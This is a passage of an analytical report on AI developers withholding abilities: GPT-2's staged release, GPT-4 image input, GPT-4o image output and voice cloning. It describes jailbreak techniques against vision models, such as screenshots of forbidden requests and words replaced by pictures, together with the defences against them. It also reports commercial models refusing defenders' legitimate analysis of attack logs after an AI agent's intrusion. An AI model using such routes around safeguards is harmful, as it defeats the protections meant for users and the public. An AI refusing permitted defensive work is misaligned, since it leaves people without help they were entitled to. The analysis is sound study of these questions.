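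Stelling and colleagues also give a reason to think that companies can improve despite competition. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 51% on the researchers' criteria, almost three times the median.

There is less agreement on a remedy. Zhu proposed that the law require developers to list every material change to a commitment, since California now requires only a justification for the revision, and the European Union's code of practice asks for an account of how and why the framework changed. Looking back on GPT-2 in 2024, Clark warned against giving regulators too much power, because governments rarely hand it back. The French developer Mistral, which received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" was itself a danger, and recommended open models instead.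 Mistral shares the critics' concern, but open models would also make most limits unenforceable.

### The questions of fact

This dispute is partly about values, such as how much a user's freedom to make jokes should count against another person's wish not to appear in them. But much of it depends on five factual questions, and the answers can differ from one limit to another.

1. Does withholding delay anyone? The date of the first comparable copy is only part of the answer. It also matters whether the people most likely to misuse the system could obtain and run that copy, and whether the announcement itself encouraged someone to make it.

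2. Was safety the real reason? Nobody outside can read a company's motives, but a limit that costs it sales is better evidence of concern than one that also attracts the press.

3. Can a limit outlast competition? Hermle and Leicht's reasoning implies that it will fall soon after a rival sells the same ability. A limit that survived for years in those conditions would count heavily against them. One that fell quickly would count less in their favour, because safeguards may have improved in the same months.

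4. Had the safeguards improved when the developer lifted the limit? This requires results from the same test before and after. A good score on the new safeguard alone could mean that the old one was just as good, and that something else prompted the decision.

5. Did harm follow? A lack of reports may mean that nothing happened or that nobody was looking, and victims of private harassment seldom appear in a company's statistics. Where harm did follow, one must still ask whether the same people would have done it with a rival's tool. And since Jang is right that prevented benefits leave few traces, the count should include what people gained once they could use the ability.

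## Does holding back a larger model delay anyone? GPT-2 and other model sizes

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for 264 days in 2019 and published three smaller versions in the meantime. Its reports, its partners' surveys and the accounts of people who copied the model show fairly clearly who had to wait and for how long.

### Four releases in nine months

The Gradient dates the announcement to 14 February, when OpenAI released the smallest GPT-2 model. OpenAI gives only the month, May, for the second model, which Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported in an article dated 7 May. OpenAI released the third on 20 August, and ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported that OpenAI released the full model on 5 November.

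| Parameters | Share of full size | Released in 2019 | Days since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million (124M) | 8% | 14 February | – |
| 355 million (355M) | 23% | by 7 May | 82 |
| 774 million (774M) | 50% | 20 August | 105 |
| 1.5 billion (1.5B) | 100% | 5 November | 77 |

If the second model came out a few days before Packt Hub's article, the first gap was slightly shorter and the second slightly longer. Writers at the time often called the two smallest models 117M and 345M.

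OpenAI published a simple detector with the May release. By August it had research agreements with Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute and the universities in Oregon and Texas. According to Solaiman and colleagues, each partner received a copy of the model, a secure way to generate text with it, or both. In return, partners updated OpenAI every four weeks and sent it any paper 30 days before submission to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as a safety ground.

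OpenAI's November report includes results from Cornell and Middlebury but describes the Oregon and Texas projects as still under way. OpenAI therefore released the full model before half of its partners had finished their projects.

### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who ran the Cornell surveys, gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article and had it write the rest. They generated 20 versions with each of the three larger models and kept the three or four most readable, as a propagandist with time to discard bad drafts might. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged the fakes credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles. The share was about 66% for the 355M model and about 75% for the two larger ones.

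Those results show GPT-2 at its best. A spammer who wants thousands of articles can't read 20 drafts of each, so in October Kreps and McCain tested the models without human selection. They took 300 stories from each model, all continuing the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and used a program to remove stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers added the three ratings and converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

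The average score was 6.07 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the full model. A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average rating of just under 3 out of 4. Readers often noticed errors and explained them away. One called a story from the 355M model very well researched, while another complained that a story from the same model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author.

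The surveys have limits. All the stories in the second survey were about one event, and the researchers tested the models one after another, so news that broke between tests could have affected the ratings. The surveys also measured only whether a story seemed credible, not whether it changed anyone's opinion.

### Why a small improvement favoured release

OpenAI said the small gap between the 774M and 1.5B models made it more inclined to publish the larger one. The 774M model was already public, so withholding the 1.5B model could prevent only the additional harm that a better model would allow. On Cornell's measure, the 1.5B model scored 0.19 points higher than the 774M model, which had scored 0.65 points higher than the next smaller model.

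This is the right comparison, but the average doesn't show that the full model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories. Of 200 readers, 19 gave it the top rating on all three questions, against 14 for the 774M model. The average matters to someone who automates spam, but a propagandist who picks out the best stories would gain more than the 0.19-point difference suggests. That difference was also too small to be statistically significant with 200 readers per model, though Kreps and McCain expected it to become so with more readers.

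Judging each release against the last has a more general problem. If a developer makes the steps small enough, no single step looks dangerous, even if they add up to a large change. The score rose by 0.84 between the 355M model and the full one. Most of that rise came with the 774M model, which OpenAI had released before anyone ran the second survey. OpenAI even said in the August announcement that the research on readers had made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

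### Propaganda and detection

Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie at Middlebury studied whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They trained four copies further, one each on white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, anarchist and jihadist writings, and generated about 50 samples from each copy using the same opening phrase about the greatest danger facing the world. They compared the most distinctive words in each set and checked whether a program could sort the samples by topic.

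The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the intended ideology. One far-right sample, however, attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because a manifesto in the training text had set out such arguments to rebut them. The experiment showed that GPT-2 could imitate propaganda cheaply, but not that the result would recruit anybody, and the researchers still planned to test it on readers. Extremists could also adapt the models that were already public, so the finding gave OpenAI little reason to withhold only the largest.

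Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than OpenAI's reported accuracy of about 95% suggests. OpenAI built its detector on Facebook's RoBERTa language model and tested it on equal numbers of human and GPT-2 texts several hundred words long. Accuracy fell below 90% for texts shorter than about 70 words, which would include many reviews and social media posts.

Even 95% accuracy is too low when most text is genuine. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts on a site are machine-written, and that the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 genuine ones, so more than four out of five flagged posts would be genuine. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 99.9%, about one in eleven flagged posts in this example would be genuine.

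In Middlebury's tests, Grover, a text generator and detector from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, missed most of the propaganda from the adapted copies but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. The low rate of false alarms is encouraging, because if Grover flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one group of accounts, investigators would have good reason to look more closely.

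OpenAI's work on detection suggests that studying only the 124M model would have been poor preparation for detecting text from the larger ones. Detectors trained on text from the larger models worked well on text from the smaller ones, but those trained on the smaller models did worse on the larger. The samples OpenAI published in May solved much of this problem because they included text from the models it was still withholding. Samples of the full model's output were more useful for training detectors than a small model people could run themselves.

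### Two readings of "no misuse"

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had watched public forums, including anonymous ones where people had organised hate campaigns or spread disinformation. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2 after the announcement, but they seemed to understand little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI later saw people discuss spam and phishing, but found no code or instructions for either.

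This may mean that hardly anyone misused GPT-2. Getting convincing messages from it consistently was still difficult without a person checking them, and someone willing to check every message could often write it instead. Or misuse may have taken place where OpenAI couldn't see it. The company acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals are hard to monitor, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

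Later evidence mostly supports the first reading, at least for news sites. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) ran a detector over 15.46 million articles from 3,074 sites. In January 2022, more than two years after the full GPT-2 became available to download, the detector classified an average of 0.39% of articles on misinformation sites as machine-written, compared with 0.88% on mainstream sites. Some of these were probably false alarms. During 2022 and 2023, the share rose by 474% on misinformation sites and by 57% on mainstream ones. The researchers also found 570 articles containing leftover phrases such as "as an AI language model", which are typical of chatbots rather than GPT-2. They did not look at phishing emails or fake reviews, where GPT-2 may have been more useful to criminals.

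Neither reading shows that the limit prevented harm. For the first six months hardly anyone outside OpenAI had a good model of that size, so the lack of misuse then doesn't show what people would have done with one. The ten weeks after the first public copy appeared are better evidence, and OpenAI still saw no significant move towards misuse.

### Who copied the model, and when

By 20 August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as the full GPT-2. But OpenAI knew of nobody who had published a model of GPT-2's full size or larger. Some developers had deliberately held models back. The group behind Grover at first published only the smaller versions, and Hugging Face, which hosts and develops AI models, decided against releasing some of its own. The delay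 therefore depended on both other developers' restraint and the difficulty of the work. OpenAI could not tell how long the restraint would last, because most groups wouldn't discuss unpublished projects.

Connor Leahy's attempt shows how little money a determined student needed. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google lent him the expensive part, a cluster of its AI chips more powerful than OpenAI's, because he asked. He had never used the chips or worked with this type of model before.

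Leahy's copy was the right size but performed poorly. Researchers often measure language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On three standard tests, GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and Leahy's copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29, according to his *Addendum*. He doubted that it wrote even as well as OpenAI's smallest model. But he thought the faults would be easy to fix and that someone could save computing time by starting from his copy, so withholding it had some practical value. However, he had already published his code and a model slightly larger than OpenAI's second one.

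Gokaslan and colleagues at Brown University succeeded in copying GPT-2. They published their copy, OpenGPT-2, between 20 and 29 August 2019, because their post announcing it mentions the 774M release of 20 August, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) interviewed Vanya Cohen about it on 29 August. They adapted Grover's code, which left them few settings to work out, and rebuilt the training text by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended. They valued the computing at about $50,000. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most tests.

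OpenGPT-2 became available 187 to 196 days after the announcement, and 68 to 77 days before OpenAI released the original. The waiting times differed greatly:

| Who | Route to a full-sized model | Wait from 14 February |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | Train one | At most about six months; Nvidia had a larger one by August |
| Skilled students with free computing | Train one | Under four months for Leahy's weak copy, about six for Brown's |
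| OpenAI's research partners | Sign an agreement | Had access by August |
| Spammers, other academics and everyone else | Download OpenGPT-2 | 187 to 196 days |

OpenAI expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources. It held them back for about six months but had very little effect in the last ten weeks or so, although some still had to wait for someone to build an easy interface.

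Withholding GPT-2 delayed independent researchers as much as it delayed spammers. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that this had slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI's results partly contradict that claim. Its detector worked better with RoBERTa than with a GPT-2 model of equal capacity, so defenders needed samples of GPT-2's text more than they needed the model.

But openness had also helped to produce that detector. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* says Facebook used OpenWebText, the students' reconstruction of the training text, to develop RoBERTa. The detector was built on RoBERTa, so OpenAI's best defence against its own model relied partly on a public substitute for data it had refused to publish.

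Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the magazine that staged release wasn't particularly useful for GPT-2 because the model was too easy to copy, but that the precedent might help with later projects. The dates largely support her view, though six months did give Cornell time to run its first survey and other researchers time to start building detectors.

### A leak, and a limit on the wrong size to cause delay

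A developer that withholds a model from the public can still lose control of it by sharing it with a few people. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after hosted access began, according to Solaiman. Stability AI had already intended to release them, but the leak shortened the delay and left almost no time for research.

Leaking a model's weights also spreads it faster than replication does. Leahy and the Brown students spent months rebuilding GPT-2 and risked ending up with a worse model, whereas a leak gives everyone the original without any training. OpenAI recognised in 2019 that each additional partner made a leak or hack more likely. Its agreements banned partners from passing the model on, and it could let them generate text securely without giving them a copy. Negotiating these precautions with each partner took a long time, which limited how many people could test the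 model.

Meta withheld a model size to check the quality of one product, not to keep an ability scarce. In July 2023 it published versions of its language model Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but held back one with 34 billion. It said it had not had enough time for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Anyone who wanted a more capable model could download the 70-billion version, so the decision delayed only people whose computers could run the 34-billion version but not the larger one. It may still have been sensible, because safety training can work less well on one model than on others in the same family, and testing the others would not necessarily reveal this.

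### When the same delay helps or harms

Withholding the larger GPT-2 models delayed spammers and independent researchers for the same length of time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when the two sides wait for different lengths of time. In this model, the value of a restriction depends on how long it delays each side, how useful the withheld system would be to each, and how many defenders the developer gives early access.

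Commey divides people into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can try to steal the weights, build their own model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers have few such options and mostly wait until a model is public. Defenders are spread across many organisations and often lack the money or contacts to find an alternative.

Each actor finds a substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the system is worth q to the actor, immediate release raises the actor's expected value at time t by q × e^(−λt). Restricting release therefore makes almost no difference at time t to an actor who would almost certainly have found a substitute by then.

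The numbers in this hypothetical example are only illustrative. Suppose there are 100 sophisticated attackers and 100 defenders, a developer withholds a model for one year, and each attacker with the model does as much harm as each defender with it prevents.

- **The delay helps.** Attackers need five years on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.2), and defenders need eight months (λ = 1.5). After a year, 82 attackers and 22 defenders still have nothing. The limit is holding back 60 more attackers than defenders.
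- **The delay harms.** Attackers need eight months and defenders need five years. After a year, 22 attackers and 82 defenders still have nothing, so the limit is holding back 60 more defenders than attackers.

Other assumptions can reverse the harmful case. If the model is five times as useful to an attacker as to a defender, keeping it from 22 attackers does more good than keeping it from 82 defenders does harm. The same happens if the limit also stops a large number of opportunists, who would otherwise all get the model on release day. The developer can also give some defenders the model at the start. If about 73 of the 100 get it and none of them leaks it, about 22 of the others are still waiting after a year, the same as the number of attackers kept from it. With GPT-2, OpenAI gave four institutions early access. The EFF, an American digital rights group, had wanted it to give the full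 model to academics.

Early access is worth little until defenders have put some protection in place. Commey calculates the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would barely raise that figure. A developer that announces a head start, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, should therefore report what defenders have fixed as well as how many months they had.

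Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, restricted access in 18.3%, and immediate publication with few safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which assumptions Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Restricted access was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider one. The simulation is stronger evidence that no policy is always best than that any particular policy is usually best.

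GPT-2 also shows a weakness in Commey's mathematical model, which assumes that each actor finds a substitute independently. OpenGPT-2 became available to everyone at once, as did Stable Diffusion's leaked weights. After such an event, both sides have the AI model, and the outcome depends on who can put it to use sooner. Commey acknowledges that the mathematical model omits both these shared shocks and leaks by defenders the developer has chosen to trust. Such leaks matter a great deal to the advice to admit more defenders, because each new recipient could pass the weights on.

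Defenders who already have access to a hosted model can also lose time if it refuses their requests. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and its staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. This is one incident, and nobody measured how long the refusals delayed the work, but it shows why a count of approved defenders can overstate how many can use a model when they need it.

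Nobody has measured the rates needed to answer the question for a model withheld today. The closest evidence Commey cites is from the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its tests from January to September 2025 had put the gap at six to ten months. These figures compare release dates, so they exclude the time an attacker needs to set up and use an open model. They suggest that a public substitute for a leading closed model could now appear about as soon as one did for OpenAI's model in 2019, but without students having to copy that particular model.

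## Is a missing modality a safety measure? Image input and output in GPT-4 and GPT-4o

In 2019 OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It explained much less when it withheld image input from customers of GPT-4, a far more capable model that it announced on 14 March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). GPT-4 could answer questions about photographs, diagrams and screenshots, but customers could send it only text. In the announcement, OpenAI called image input a research preview and said it was working with a single partner to prepare it for wider use, but did not name any danger specific to images.

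Other explanations for the delay appeared that same month. Fast Company Middle East reported that OpenAI was running additional safety tests, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company was still working to make the feature faster. Both could be true, which makes this delay harder to interpret than GPT-2's.

### From one partner to every customer

The partner was Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Its employees began testing in early February 2023, about five weeks before the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*. The company built Be My AI, which describes a photo from the user's phone and answers follow-up questions about it. A blind person could, for example, photograph the inside of a fridge and ask what to cook. The trial also had a business purpose, and the company's chief executive called the technology "an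 enormous commercial opportunity".

Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool from March to early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 and was requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which uses the name GPT-4V for GPT-4 with image input.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, opened image input to the public before OpenAI did. *Furthering our AI ambitions* (Mehdi and Spataro, 2023) announced on 18 July that anyone could upload images to Bing Chat, which used GPT-4 to interpret them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) followed on 25 September, promising the feature to paying customers within two weeks. Developers got a preview through the API at OpenAI's first DevDay conference, which Microsoft dates to 6 November. The Decoder (2024) reported general availability in the API on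 9 April 2024.

| Who could send images to GPT-4 | Starting date | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Be My Eyes employees | early February 2023 | about 5 weeks before |
| Anyone using Bing Chat | 18 July 2023 | 126 |
| ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise customers | 25 September 2023 | 195 |
| Developers, in preview | 6 November 2023 | 237 |
| Developers, general availability | 9 April 2024 | 392 |

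The Bing and ChatGPT dates mark the start of gradual rollouts, so some customers waited a little longer. The delay lasted 126 days for ordinary customers, because Bing was open to everyone, and 195 days for customers using OpenAI's own products.

Developers waited for image input partly because OpenAI had a waiting list even for the text version of GPT-4, which it opened to all developers only in July. They got image input about four months after text. OpenAI has since removed the limit on image input. Its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists the feature on free and paid plans, and people can attach photos on the mobile website without signing in.

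### What OpenAI tested in the meantime

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, so it had more than eight months to study the model before ChatGPT customers could use it. Besides the Be My Eyes trial, it gave over a thousand other testers access for three months. It sampled their requests from July and August to learn how often people asked the model to identify someone, give medical advice or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs.

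To study how well the model identified people in photos, OpenAI used pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, who stood in for less public people. It trained the model to refuse such requests, and reported that the model refused more than 98% of the time and that its accuracy fell to 0%. Any answers it still gave would therefore be wrong, but a wrong identification can still harm the person named.

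OpenAI also tested for "ungrounded inferences", conclusions that the picture doesn't support, such as which of two people is more dangerous or what job a woman has. Early versions of the model often relied on stereotypes when asked to choose between options and explain the choice. When a tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model talked about body weight. After further training, it refused every request for an ungrounded inference in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI described this approach as conservative and hoped to allow some low-risk questions about people later.

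Images also gave users a new way around the safeguards on text. A user could upload a screenshot of a forbidden request, which a filter for typed words would miss. OpenAI responded by extracting any text from each image and checking it as if the user had typed it. With this check and its training, the model refused all of the forbidden requests that OpenAI had turned into screenshots, which was OpenAI's internal target.

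A subtler trick replaces single words with pictures, such as a photo of a knife for "kill". OpenAI had GPT-4 pick the two most harmful phrases in each forbidden text request in its collection, replaced them with pictures from the web, and asked people to remove the examples that no longer made sense. After OpenAI trained the model on the rest, it refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice.

OpenAI was less satisfied with how the model refused. It counted only concise refusals as correct, and their share rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences. Concise refusals matter more for users' convenience than for safety, but these figures come from the same test before and after OpenAI's work on the model. They show that OpenAI was still changing the model's behaviour, and still had improvements to make, when the model launched.

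Other weaknesses were more serious. Testers with medical training found that the model could answer a question about a scan correctly once and wrongly the next time, and that it could confuse the patient's left and right sides. OpenAI said the model was not fit for any medical function. The model misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from diagrams of their chemical structure, and gave flawed instructions for making a dangerous synthetic opioid. It usually refused to write about a well-known hate group that the user named, but sometimes praised a more obscure one when shown its symbol. The order of the pictures could also affect an answer. When a tester uploaded two state flags and asked where to move, the model favoured whichever flag came first.

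OpenAI released the feature with all these faults and relied on warnings where it lacked a dependable safeguard. Its protections were strongest for people who appear in somebody else's picture and much weaker for users who might believe a wrong diagnosis. So the end of the delay means only that OpenAI considered the remaining risks acceptable, not that it had solved the ones it had studied.

### The dispute over faces

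For a few months, blind testers could ask the app what people looked like. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, tried it on a social media picture whose caption said only that it showed a blond woman looking happy. The app told him that she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could then ask about her shoes. Later, the app stopped giving him information about faces and said they had been obscured for privacy reasons. Mosen thought he should have the same information as a sighted person, according to a July 2023 New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald.

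Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the model could recognise mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It could identify Sam Altman but not his employees. She also warned that it might make up a name for someone who was almost famous. OpenAI also worried that the model might misstate people's gender or emotions. The newspaper reported that Illinois and Europe require companies to get consent before they use biometric information such as a faceprint.

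Be My Eyes sided with its users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, published on 18 September 2023. The company accepted that identifying people by their faces raised complicated legal questions, but its users were asking for descriptions. Without these, they could not check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The company also warned that the app might now refuse some pictures of people altogether.

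OpenAI accepted the distinction a week later. It said it was designing a way for Be My Eyes to describe people's faces without naming them, but gave no date. In ChatGPT, it significantly limited what the model would say about people.

Blurring a face before the model receives the picture removes everything about it, so the model can't describe a smile or name the person. Training the model to refuse identification requests leaves the face visible, so the model can still describe it. With this second method, however, a user may be able to get around the refusal by prompting.

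Even describing a person can raise safety concerns. OpenAI trained the model to refuse most requests about traits such as age and race, which are among the first things a sighted friend might mention. It had found that the model recognised race, gender and age about equally well across groups, but argued that equal accuracy does not prevent harm.

Mosen's argument for equal access also applies to recognising people, not just describing them, because sighted people recognise their friends. OpenAI conceded this and hoped to let blind people do the same someday. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* proposed a law that would ban software from identifying strangers but let people use it to recognise those they already know, as Google Photos does within a user's own collection. One reader suggested, as a practical test, asking whether the user or the app supplies the pictures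 for comparison. A blind woman could then label photos of her friends and have her phone name them when they walked in, while passers-by stayed anonymous. At launch, however, GPT-4 also refused to say whether two photos showed the same person, which is the comparison such a tool needs.

In 2023 the limit on identification probably protected few people from a determined stalker. PimEyes and Clearview AI, which specialise in searching for faces, identified people far better than GPT-4. The big chatbots were cautious, but their makers were not always consistent. Google's Bard deleted uploaded pictures of people, while Google Lens, the company's visual search tool, correctly named Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that Bing Chat blurred a face and then recommended ways to find the person elsewhere.

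The history of face search also suggests that voluntary limits last only until someone less scrupulous comes along. Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said in 2011 that the company had built such technology and withheld it. Around 2017 Hoan Ton-That, who by his own account was no expert, started building Clearview from published academic research. According to *Understanding AI*, an Illinois privacy law and a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, did more to contain Clearview than voluntary restraint did. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its technology to individual customers anywhere in the United States.

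### The refusal to name people outlasted the delay

Long after it let customers upload pictures, OpenAI still trained its o3 and o4-mini models to refuse to identify people, according to their April 2025 system card (OpenAI, 2025). On ordinary requests to identify someone, both models and the older o1 scored a perfect 1. On requests designed to trick them, o3 scored 0.95, o4-mini 0.88 and o1 0.77. These tests differ from those of 2023, so the numbers don't show whether the refusals had become more reliable since GPT-4V.

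That system card came out 569 days after ChatGPT began to accept images, so the narrow limit had already lasted almost three times as long as the delay to the whole modality. The narrow limit was easier to keep commercially. Withholding image input deprived every customer of a feature that the company had advertised, while few people will give up a chatbot because it won't name a stranger. In 2023, OpenAI's largest competitors were refusing or blurring pictures of people, so a customer who disliked the limit had no obvious chatbot to switch to.

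Recent evidence is more limited. OpenAI's current developer guide, which covers GPT-6 Astra, says that the system blocks CAPTCHAs for safety reasons and that the model is unsuitable for interpreting medical scans. The guide therefore still includes two of the concerns from 2023. Neither it nor the current help page on image inputs mentions identifying people, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's latest models still refuse to do so.

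### Why OpenAI waited

The best evidence for a shortage of computing capacity comes from a private meeting in London in May 2023, where Altman spoke to about 20 developers and company founders. One of them, Raza Habib of the start-up Humanloop, published an account but later took it down at OpenAI's request. A copy survives as Readwise's *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*. Habib reported that OpenAI planned to offer image input in 2024 and could not extend it to everyone "until after more GPUs come online". GPUs are the specialised chips that run AI models.

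Altman had little reason to invent a shortage that made his company look unreliable to its customers, although developers might also have been more sympathetic to a lack of chips than to safety concerns. His account also fits the delay of another feature. *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023) reported that few customers had received a promised version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer documents, and that Altman blamed the same shortage. Reading a long document raises no question about faces, so OpenAI was evidently delaying features for reasons unrelated to misuse.

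But OpenAI released image input in September 2023, at least three months earlier than Altman had said. Either more chips arrived or the company decided to use the ones it had for images. Competition may explain the change. That September The Information reported that OpenAI was racing to launch the feature before Google released Gemini, which would also handle text and images. According to Longport's *AI Sets off a New Wave?*, the same report attributed the long wait mainly to fears that people would use the model to solve CAPTCHAs and track individuals by their faces. These accounts are compatible, since safety concerns may have delayed the feature in spring and competition may then have pushed OpenAI to resolve them before Gemini's release.

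Prices are another clue about capacity. In November OpenAI charged developers $0.00765 to have its new GPT-4 Turbo model read an image of 1080 by 1080 pixels, the same price as 765 tokens, the pieces of words by which it bills for text. That many tokens would have cost about $0.023, three times as much, at the original GPT-4's rate. The lower rate suggests that OpenAI could serve images to developers more cheaply by then, though prices don't necessarily reflect costs. The lower rate can't explain the September launch, which came before GPT-4 Turbo.

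Microsoft offered image input to the public in Bing, with faces blurred, 69 days before OpenAI did, which complicates every explanation of OpenAI's delay. By July, Microsoft had both a workable safeguard for faces and enough computing power to open the feature. But Microsoft had its own data centres, so OpenAI may still have been short of chips for ChatGPT. Or OpenAI may have wanted a better safeguard than blurring, which its blind testers were already complaining about.

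The law explains little of the wider delay. Consent rules on biometric information give a company reason to be careful with faces, but a photo of a broken grill contains no biometric information. A developer worried only about those rules could blur faces and release everything else, as Microsoft did.

The case for a safety motive is much stronger for the limit on faces than for the delay as a whole. Blurring faces doesn't save computing power, so a shortage of chips wouldn't explain it. Face description was also already working when OpenAI removed it, and Mosen and others who had been using it wanted it back. OpenAI may have been thinking of lawsuits as much as privacy, but here the law and the safeguard protect the same people.

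### GPT-4o's image output

OpenAI took even longer to release GPT-4o's image generation. It showed examples on 13 May 2024 and launched the feature 316 days later, on 25 March 2025. The vague reasons it had given for delaying the model's speech applied to images too.

During the delay, ChatGPT customers could still make pictures with DALL·E 3, a separate and older model, so only a better tool was withheld. The improvement was considerable. When Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, uploaded a selfie and asked the new model to add a bear, the man in the result was clearly still him. The ability to preserve a person's likeness makes such a tool attractive for family photos and also useful for harassing someone.

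Some details of the launch seem inconsistent with a delay mainly for safety. Google's Gemini had offered the same kind of image generation first, so withholding it from GPT-4o no longer kept the ability scarce. OpenAI's rules on depicting public figures were also looser than those for DALL·E, where it had tried to block such images entirely. The company may have used the ten months to build more precise safeguards that allowed looser rules, or it may have changed its mind about what to permit.

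Product quality doesn't fully explain the delay either. In Willison's picture, the model garbled the words on his T-shirt and gave him an extra earphone, so OpenAI evidently wasn't waiting for perfection. The length of the delay is also weak evidence of its motive. GPT-4o's speech reached programmers about five months sooner, even though OpenAI had treated a voice that could imitate people as a serious risk.

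### Telling a safety delay from an ordinary one

Running safety tests during a delay doesn't prove that the tests caused it. A company that is short of chips can test its model while it waits, and then publish an honest system card when the chips arrive. The GPT-4V tests were extensive and useful, but they would probably look much the same whether OpenAI delayed the release for safety or for lack of chips.

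Dates would help outsiders judge whether a modality was withheld for safety more than test scores would. OpenAI had an internal target of refusing 100% of forbidden requests in screenshots. If it had published when it set that target and when the model met it, outsiders could see whether the launch followed soon after. If a model met the target in June but launched in September, something else must have delayed it. A dated list of everything still blocking a launch would help even more, particularly if it showed who could stop the release.

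It would also help to know how the company chose its early users. A company short of chips will limit how much everyone uses a feature, whereas one that fears misuse will consider who the users are and what they want it for. OpenAI's choice of Be My Eyes fits both explanations, since its 200 blind testers were few and unlikely to use the feature for stalking. The group grew to 16,000 only after OpenAI had started to obscure faces, as one would expect if the company was waiting for a safeguard, but more chips arriving over the summer would also explain the growth.

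The most practical approach is to compare the withheld feature with a version that leaves out the dangerous part. If faces are the problem, a developer can offer image input with faces blurred, and any further delay needs another reason. Microsoft did this with GPT-4, and OpenAI has never explained publicly why ChatGPT's customers had to wait another ten weeks for image input.

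## Can a limit last while rivals sell the same ability? Voice cloning and preset voices

Customers of OpenAI's own products waited 195 days for GPT-4's image input. They have waited far longer for voice cloning, although other companies were selling it before OpenAI announced its version. On 29 March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that can read any text aloud in a person's voice, using a 15-second recording of that person speaking. In October 2026, about two and a half years later, OpenAI still let only approved customers copy a voice from a recording.

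### A cloning model behind the preset voices

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. According to the company's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a particular speaker would make when reading a text. To produce speech, it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result resembles the speaker in the audio sample it is given. It needs no extra training for each new speaker.

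The public was using Voice Engine six months before OpenAI announced it. In September 2023 it supplied ChatGPT's first five voices, and in November OpenAI offered developers six preset voices through its API. Professional actors had recorded a 15-second sample for each of the six, so these preset voices were already clones, made with the actors' agreement. OpenAI withheld only the option for users to supply a different sample.

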